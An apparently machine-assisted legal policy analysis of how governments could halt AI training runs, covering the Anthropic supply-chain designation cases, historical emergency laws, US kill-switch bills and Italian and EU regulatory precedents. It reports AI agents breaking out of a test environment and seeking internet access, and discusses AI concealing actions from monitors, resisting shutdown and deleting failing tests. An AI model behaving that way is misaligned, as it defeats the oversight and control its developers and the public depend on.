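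The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin thought this meant covert attacks, not an open disagreement about a contract. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin noted that Anthropic could easily have explained this if officials had asked. The day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal, which made the supposed danger hard to believe.

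Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before a hearing, and gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Officials could make a similar argument about AI if they had evidence that someone was about to copy a dangerous model's weights to a server abroad. They would need that evidence when they acted, since Lin held that a general appeal to national security wasn't enough.

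Hegseth's other designation relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, which Congress passed in 2018. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The agency must normally notify the company before it acts, but can delay the notice if an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and didn't try to answer them. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable financial harm, but thought this was less serious than forcing the military to keep using an unwanted supplier during a war.

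The same three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25, 206 days after Hegseth signed it. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing things government users wanted. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product, so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The majority also thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. It found no due process violation, since the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

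That later review was slow enough that many training runs would be over before it finished. Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration in early June, three months after the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree. Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the government. Congress may also intervene. A defence bill it was considering in July would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company as a supply-chain risk for refusing contract terms, according to *Dispatch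 from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Why some orders lasted for months

The table counts from each president's or secretary's first order. For the Anthropic designation that Lin blocked, it counts from the social media posts.

| Order | Legal basis | Days until a judge ruled against it | Time in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | No specific statute | 21 | 55 days |
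| WeChat removal, 2020 | IEEPA | 44 | None |
| TikTok removal, 2020 | IEEPA | 52 | None |
| Tariffs, 2025 | IEEPA | 116 | About a year |
| Anthropic, California case | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 27 | 34 days |
| Anthropic, Washington case | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Upheld | More than eight months |

The orders that lasted weren't necessarily the ones with the best legal basis. Pine ruled against the steel seizure faster than Beeler and Nichols ruled against the app bans, and the Supreme Court eventually agreed with him, but the seizure continued because an appeals court suspended his injunction. The tariffs stayed in effect after their first court loss for the same reason. A developer that wanted to restart training would therefore have to win before a trial judge and then persuade an appeals court not to suspend the ruling.

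Courts seem quicker to block government actions that restrict speech than ones that cause financial losses. The government can refund a tariff, but a court can't restore a lost chance to speak. Anthropic's two cases fit this pattern. Lin treated the designation as punishment for speech and blocked it, while the D.C. Circuit saw the company's losses as mainly financial and refused a stay. A developer under a halt order would lose money and perhaps its lead over competitors, so it would probably have a harder time getting a stay than the WeChat users did. It might have more success if officials had publicly attacked its opinions before issuing the order, as Trump and Hegseth did with Anthropic.

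Judges also consider the harm that suspending an order would cause. In 1952, suspending the order meant a steel strike during a war. In April 2026, it would have meant judges telling the military whose software to use, also during a war. If the government had credible evidence that a training run was dangerous, a judge would be reluctant to let the run restart before a full hearing. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a decision about what the Pentagon buys, and judges give the government far more freedom when it chooses what to buy than when it orders a company to stop its own work.

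These cases suggest that a presidential halt with a doubtful legal basis could still last several weeks, and perhaps the whole of a short training run. But a developer in California could ask a local judge for a TRO the same day, because IEEPA, unlike the 2018 procurement law, doesn't require challenges to be filed in a particular court. If the halt rested only on the president's constitutional powers, or on a few foreign shareholdings, the judge might grant the TRO within a day or two, and the government would then need an appeals court to act just as quickly.

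## New legislation: how fast Congress has acted, and the AI shutdown bills of 2026

The biggest legal problem with a presidential halt is that no existing law clearly authorises one, and a new statute would solve it. Congress can act quickly. It passed an emergency banking law in a single day in 1933 and a bank rescue in about two weeks in 2008. AI legislation has moved more slowly. Two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would let officials shut down dangerous AI models, and one of them expressly covers training. Neither had become law by December 5, which was 137 days after the announcement.

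### One day in 1933

Michigan's governor closed every bank in the state on February 14, 1933, and the banking panic spread. Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4 and closed all the country's banks by proclamation on March 6. His legal authority was doubtful, because he relied on a First World War statute about trade with enemy countries.

Roosevelt sent Congress a bill on March 9. Officials, including some who had worked for his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had drafted it over the preceding days. The House debated it for about 40 minutes, and most members never saw a printed copy. The Senate passed it 73–7, and Roosevelt signed it that evening.

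The Emergency Banking Act also approved the closure Roosevelt had already ordered. A president who halted an AI training run on doubtful authority could ask Congress for similar approval, and courts generally accept such approval if Congress could have authorised the action beforehand. The original order would have to stay in force only until Congress voted, which in 1933 was three days after Roosevelt's order.

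### Four days in 2022, two weeks in 2008

By late November 2022, four of the twelve US freight rail unions had rejected a proposed contract, and a strike could have begun on December 9. On Monday, November 28, President Biden asked Congress to impose the contract. The House passed the bill on Wednesday, the Senate passed it on Thursday, and Biden signed it on Friday.

A board that Biden appointed in July had recommended terms in August, and negotiators had settled the details in September, so Congress only had to make the deal binding. Many members also wanted paid sick leave for the workers, but Congress voted on that separately, so its failure in the Senate didn't delay the main law.

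The 2008 bank rescue was harder to pass. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, failed on September 15. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for authority to spend $700 billion on troubled assets. His proposal was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The House rejected a longer version on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell about 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on October 1. The House accepted it on October 3, and President Bush signed it within hours.

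Congress restored judicial review in the final law but limited it. For Paulson's main powers, judges could grant an injunction only to remedy a constitutional violation, and they had to rule on any request for a temporary restraining order within three days. An AI law could include the same two rules.

| Law | Earlier warning | From warning to signature | From request to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
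| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Michigan's banks close | 23 days | Same day |
| Rail labour law, 2022 | First union rejects the contract | 53 days | 4 days |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails | 18 days | 13 days |

All three presidents wanted these laws, and members of Congress could see the harm that delay would do. Banks were shut, a strike date was set, and the stock market reacted within minutes of the failed vote. A dangerous training run might produce no public sign, and the best evidence for stopping it could be secret or disputed.

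Congress could prepare for an AI emergency by having a bill ready, as Roosevelt's officials did. The bills of 2026 are useful for that even if they fail, because a later Congress could reintroduce one. But Congress would still need a willing president, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

### The TikTok law

A statute can also survive every court challenge and still do very little. In 2020, judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use emergency powers to remove TikTok from American app stores. Congress provided the legal authority in 2024 with a law written for the purpose. The bill was introduced on March 5, and President Biden signed it 50 days later, on April 24. It helped that House leaders attached the measure to a large foreign aid package.

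The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app. If it didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available after January 19, 2025, would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok sued in the D.C. Circuit, the only court where the law allowed a challenge, and lost in December 2024. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing the case.

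TikTok shut down its American service on the evening of January 18 and restored it the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay the ban. On January 20, he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single 90-day extension, and only if a sale was well advanced. Trump kept renewing his order anyway, until ByteDance completed a deal for the American business in January 2026, a year after the law's deadline.

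The threat of penalties alone kept TikTok out of Apple's and Google's app stores for almost four weeks. The companies restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they wouldn't be punished. An AI developer would probably also stop training if a valid law required it, and might restart if the president promised not to enforce the law. Judges can block an official who exceeds a statute, but they very rarely force the government to enforce a statute against someone else.

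### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would authorize the secretary of homeland security to order an AI system shut down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced the hack, so the hack may have influenced the bill's timing more than its wording.

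The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. They would first have to conclude that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- interference by an AI system with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
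- concealment of the system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could require the company to stop inference (running a model to produce output), cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. This check would be especially valuable for a halt to training, because outsiders can't otherwise see whether training has stopped.

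A company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day. Defying an order for a month could cost up to $600 million, which a large developer could in theory afford, but the Justice Department could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no special limits on a stay, so the company could seek a stay immediately under the ordinary rules.

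If the court refused, the halt could last a long time, because the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one.

### Does the Kill Switch Act cover training?

The Kill Switch Act's list of actions doesn't mention training. The list isn't exhaustive, so the secretary could argue that a proportionate response to a serious incident includes halting further training. An order to stop inference would more certainly affect reinforcement learning, which can't continue unless the model generates output, but pretraining might continue.

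The definitions make this harder for the government. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and a developer could argue that an unfinished run hadn't reached that figure. The bill also applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, so a company that trained a powerful model without selling anything would fall outside it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably qualify through their older products, but it is unclear whether the incident would have to involve one of those products.

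*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, press release, 2026) describes the bill as a response to incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". That description supports a narrow reading of the bill. The press release also presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face hack and the export-control letter to Anthropic, but the bill's text doesn't clearly cover either.

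The bill might not cover the hack, because the hack came out of a test and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this difficulty. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside Hugging Face's servers had left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would have relied on that phrase. The bill applies more clearly to the agents' attempts to get online in May, because they happened during training.

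The June dispute began with a jailbreak, and nobody reported that Anthropic's models had escaped control. A jailbreak that causes no serious damage doesn't obviously match any of the four triggers. A worrying test result, such as OpenAI's finding in August that its Astra model had crossed a critical safety threshold, doesn't obviously match one either, so the secretary would have to wait for an incident before acting.

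Reporting would also be slow, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, the same as under California's law. That deadline would have been too late to make a difference in July.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is much clearer about training. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its emergency section would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

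The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a cyberattack by the model, help with a weapon, escape from its developer's control, or certain other conduct. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, even if the catastrophe is not close. A developer would surely ask a court for a stricter reading.

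The secretary could start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary conclusion about the danger. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary could skip both steps if the danger was too urgent, but would have to give the reasons in writing. The order would take effect as soon as the government served it.

The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. A provisional order would expire after at most 45 days, or sooner if the secretary didn't issue a final order within a week of the hearing decision.

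A final order would require a written explanation of the facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making new findings. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, DC. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days and would review the order under the usual arbitrary-and-capricious test.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
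|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Covers training | Unclear | Yes |
| Trigger | Incident that has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Officials' deadline to review it | 5 days after a request | 30 days after a request |
| Earliest court challenge | Immediately | After a final order, in most cases |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods |
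| Maximum civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

Wilfully violating a FRONTIER Act order would also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The U.S. attorney general could get an injunction to enforce an order without proving irreparable harm, which would be the hardest part of the usual test to meet for an AI danger. State attorneys general could enforce the bill's reporting duties, but only the U.S. attorney general could enforce an order. A president could therefore leave an order unenforced, as with TikTok.

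### Forty-five days without a judge

Courts couldn't suspend a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, except in a case claiming that the emergency section or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A training run could stay stopped for six weeks before any judge considered the evidence. By contrast, an appeals court suspended the workplace vaccination standard one day after publication.

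This is the bill's biggest advantage for officials and probably its weakest point in court. In 1981, the Supreme Court accepted immediate mine closures partly because owners who asked for temporary relief got an answer within five days. The Kill Switch Act gives the secretary five days to answer, while the FRONTIER Act allows 30. A developer losing its lead over competitors could reasonably argue that 30 days is too slow.

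The exception for constitutional claims may also be too narrow. It mentions challenges to the law itself, but not claims that officials used a valid law to punish a company for its opinions, as Judge Rita Lin found the government had done to Anthropic. A court might still hear such a claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

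The bill would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out emergency orders based on stretched readings of older laws. A commerce secretary might try to avoid the limit by giving another reason for the restriction. In the June letter to Anthropic, for instance, Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

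### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed in July

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Unlike California's law, it counts any loss of control of a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own models on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 23. An order served that day would have come two days before OpenAI stopped all related training.

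The gain could have been much larger if the internet access that agents had obtained by May 26 counted as a loss of control. OpenAI would then have had to report it by about May 29, some 40 days before the July breakout. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a commerce secretary seems very unlikely to halt a training run over an unauthorised download.

The bill would also require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November update would guarantee the organisation's reviewers embedded access. They would be closer to resident mine inspectors than anything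 else in the bills, but they couldn't order a stop themselves.

This system would take time to set up. The government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have at least another year after the first suitable organisation got its licence. The emergency power, however, would apparently be available as soon as the president signed the bill.

### Other ways to stop training

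Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress itself would impose the pause, so no official would have to find that a particular training run was dangerous. Developers could still challenge the law as unconstitutional, but they couldn't argue that Congress had never authorised the halt.

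A ban would be slow to pass but quick to apply once in force. Congress doesn't have to justify a general law company by company, whereas the Interior Department had to justify its drilling moratorium rig by rig. The difficulty is the ban's breadth, because somebody would have to decide which models had the forbidden traits, and those decisions could end up in court.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more selective approach in November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

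The wait would give officials time to examine a model before the developer uses it for further training, which no emergency order can do. It would also require the developer to stop even if officials did nothing, whereas under an emergency power the developer keeps training until they act. The evaluators could shorten the time it takes officials to learn of a problem, which accounted for most of the delay in July. Amodei opposes a general pause.

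California published its own recommendations on November 18. They would let the state order dangerous models shut down immediately in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The plan also calls for independent testing throughout training and would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

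It is less clear whether the shutdown power would cover training. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the power in terms of releases, but a cap on recursive self-improvement would have to restrict development. The recommendations are a framework for legislation, so lawmakers would still have to decide which official can order a shutdown, what evidence the order requires and how it can be appealed.

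Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act a day after California's announcement. Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A power to block releases would come too late to stop a model from becoming dangerous during training.

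### Could a government misuse the power?

Officials who can stop any frontier model can also threaten to stop one for political reasons. This worry is realistic, since Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that the bill would give CISA far too much discretion to decide what counts as a dangerous AI system.

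The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu replies that the government is already shutting down models without a suitable law, since the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. Lieu wants a clear authority and process. That is a good argument for legislation, but a stronger one for the FRONTIER Act than for Lieu's own Kill Switch Act, which would add a new power and leave the old ones in place. An administration that preferred weaker judicial review could still send another export-control letter.

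The FRONTIER Act has better protections in this respect. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days, publish final orders with any necessary redactions, and state the conditions for lifting them. A second provisional order on the same subject would need materially different facts. These rules wouldn't prevent a politically motivated halt of several weeks, but they would make it harder to repeat.

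Rozenshtein discussed the case for preparing early with Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI in the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026). Winter and Bullock want governments to build the expertise to regulate AI well before they need it, without committing to detailed rules too soon. A standing shutdown power fits that approach only if the agency has people who can judge the evidence. Otherwise, the secretary would depend on the developer or its competitors for technical advice, much as officials relied on a warning from Amazon in June.

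### Unclear triggers

The broadest trigger in the Kill Switch Act is a system's pursuit of an unintended goal. An AI agent that deletes a failing software test instead of fixing the program might qualify. The secretary could not shut down a whole model over that, because the response must be proportionate, but developers would have little idea what behaviour would justify a shutdown. They might also become less willing to record such behaviour.

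Bureau of AI, a compliance blog, makes a similar complaint about California's plan and the SAFE AI outline, arguing that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" leave officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. It recommends listing observable signs in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid because nobody can list every way a new model might become dangerous. The FAA's emergency power is also broadly worded, though the FAA has detailed aircraft standards to rely on. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, officials must apply them before making a final finding. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any, and a provisional order could come before the final finding.

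CyberScoop also objects to using revenue and computing costs to decide which companies the Kill Switch Act covers, since neither measures how dangerous an agent is. The criticism is fair, although computing power does roughly indicate ability. Revenue is a worse measure for a halt to training, because a model earns nothing until its developer sells access to it.

### Would a kill switch make people safer?

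The opinion article in CyberScoop compares a mandatory kill switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The article warns that attackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism in the same way and take down banks, power grids or water systems that relied on AI agents. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, goes further, claiming that a kill switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

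The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak, as the CyberScoop article partly concedes. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop their own systems, but it wouldn't give the government a secret key or remote control. Attackers also already have such mechanisms to target, since Anthropic turned off its models for every customer within five hours in June and OpenAI's central control system can halt output in 35 seconds.

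Sudden outages are a more serious concern. If hospitals or electricity companies depended on a model, shutting it down could injure people. The bill would require the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and companies might have to switch customers to a backup or an older model. Halting a training run carries much less of this risk, because models already in use can keep working.

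A shutdown order could also create false confidence. It can't recall stolen or published weights, and it may fail if the model has locked its operators out. The bill's supporters answer that companies have no legal duty even to keep a working off switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the groups backing the bill, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI more if developers can stop it.

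Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down advanced AI systems. The office describes the question as being about companies' ability to stop a system, so the poll is weaker evidence of support for letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

### Where the bills stand

The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, so he will help set the agenda when they take control of the House in January.

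The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has changed since July. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but its text had not appeared by the end of the month.

The main change concerns state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the aim as avoiding a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan's revision would let states keep stricter rules. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, so the revision may bring the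 two bills' supporters closer together. But the FRONTIER Act could also lose some Republican votes as a result.

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Sanders and Casar's ban has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's proposals have no legal force, and Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed them as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

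The Senate has moved no faster. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce another kill switch bill in mid-September, and Senator Josh Hawley had a separate AI safety bill. But senators said none of the proposals was moving, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by then the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone.

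California may act sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency statute would take effect as soon as Becerra signed it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

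## Italy, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Congress and California are still debating emergency powers over AI, but Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, has already used its powers to restrict two chatbots. It restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, ten days after a data leak, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, two days after sending the company its first questions. The European Union has newer powers written for AI models, but it seems never to have used them to restrict a model. British ministers could probably ban a training run within a day, under a law that no British government appears to have used. The ban would soon lapse unless Parliament approved it.

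### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that it could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' credit cards. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation after reading press reports, according to its later decision in the case (*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*).

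A board of four runs the Garante. If a case is too urgent to wait for a meeting, the president can act alone, but the measure lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next available meeting, within 30 days. The president, Pasquale Stanzione, used this procedure on March 30, 2023, to issue the order against OpenAI (*Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023*). The order took effect when OpenAI received it. The Garante sent the company its first questions on April 4, five days after the order.

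Stanzione acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets regulators limit or ban the processing of personal data. He found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and hadn't told people how it used their data. He also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and didn't check users' ages. He ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison, and the company risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

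ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a ban on the service. OpenAI blocked access from Italy (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). By April 1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company would immediately stop offering ChatGPT there (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

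OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on April 5 and soon asked it to lift the restriction. The board ratified Stanzione's order on April 8. On April 11 it issued the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, which listed nine measures, and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, due by April 30. For example, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, and ask users their age.

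OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the seven conditions, although it was still researching how to correct false information about people. ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day, 29 days after the order (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023).

OpenAI could have challenged the order in an ordinary Italian court. As a foreign company, it had 60 days to file. A judge can suspend such an order before deciding the case, and can do so without a hearing if the company faces imminent and irreparable harm. OpenAI chose to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so no court ruled on the order.

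The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point. A commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026), written before the court published its reasons, argued that the underlying privacy violations were difficult to dispute. The annulment is therefore weak evidence that the 2023 stop was unlawful, and it came almost three years after the stop ended.

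### DeepSeek, 2025

The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two Chinese companies behind the service what personal data they collected and what they used to train their model. It gave them 20 days to answer, according to its press statement *AI* (2025).

The companies answered almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that the GDPR did not apply to them. They had also removed the app from Italian app stores, but officials found that the website still worked for people who had already registered. On January 30, the board ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The order, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, describes the restriction as "definitive", although the board imposed it before completing its investigation.

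The Garante acted quickly partly because the companies behind DeepSeek denied that European law applied to them, which gave it little reason to wait for the rest of the 20 days. The order was harder to enforce than to issue. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and had not appointed a representative in the EU, so Italian officials had few ways to punish it. OpenAI had a good reason to cooperate because it wanted to return to Italy.

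### Could a privacy order stop a training run?

The GDPR applies to training that uses personal data, and large collections of web pages contain a great deal of it. A developer probably couldn't find every passage about an Italian in them, so if the Garante banned the use of Italians' personal data, the developer might have to pause pretraining. Anthropic similarly had to cut off all its customers because it couldn't tell which were foreign.

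In practice, the Garante has not gone that far. Stanzione criticised OpenAI's training in 2023, but the board's conditions were disclosure, a new legal justification and a way for people to object. OpenAI put an objection form online and relied on its "legitimate interest" in using the data, which the GDPR allows in some circumstances. The Garante did not require OpenAI to retrain or delete a model.

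The Irish regulator came closer to stopping training in August 2024, when it asked the High Court in Dublin to bar X, the social media company, from using European users' public posts to train its Grok model. X agreed within days to suspend that use, about three months after it had begun. X could still train Grok on other data, so the case did not halt the model's development.

A privacy order would be even less useful against reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which may involve little personal data. The regulator would also have to show a connection to Europe. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they process data in connection with offering a service to people in the EU, and a developer could argue that it had not decided whether to release the new model there. Most importantly, the law protects people's privacy and other rights in their data, so a court might see a privacy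 order as a pretext if officials were really worried about cyberattacks.

Italy would also find it harder to act alone against OpenAI today. In 2023 OpenAI had no EU office that would have put one country's regulator in charge. It has since set up its European business in Ireland, so the Irish regulator normally takes the lead. Another country's regulator can still act in an emergency, but only within its own territory and for at most three months.

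### The AI Act's steps to a restriction

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which include all the frontier models. The Commission's AI Office does most of the work. A case could go through five steps:

1. **Alert.** A panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, under *Article 90* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it. A majority of the panel's members must agree, according to the European Union's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).
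2. **Information request.** The Commission asks the developer for documents and other information. The European Commission's *Article 91* has no standard deadline, so officials set one in each request.
3. **Evaluation.** The AI Office consults a board of representatives from the member states and then tests the model or has experts test it. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials again choose the deadline for giving them access.
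4. **Request for measures.** The Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows talks beforehand, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks binding.
5. **Restriction.** The developer carries out the request or risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

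The Commission can skip some of these steps. It doesn't need an alert to request information or start an evaluation. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawing a model doesn't mention one. Officials who already had good evidence could therefore argue that they could go straight to a withdrawal. They would need to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work.

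Developers have a right to be heard before the Commission acts. The provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends an existing product safety rule to AI models. That rule, in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), gives a company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, officials can act first, but they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly.

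If the Commission allowed one week for documents, another for access to the model, and ten working days to hear the developer, the process would take about four weeks, not counting time for testing or for officials to decide. If the developer refused to comply, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine.

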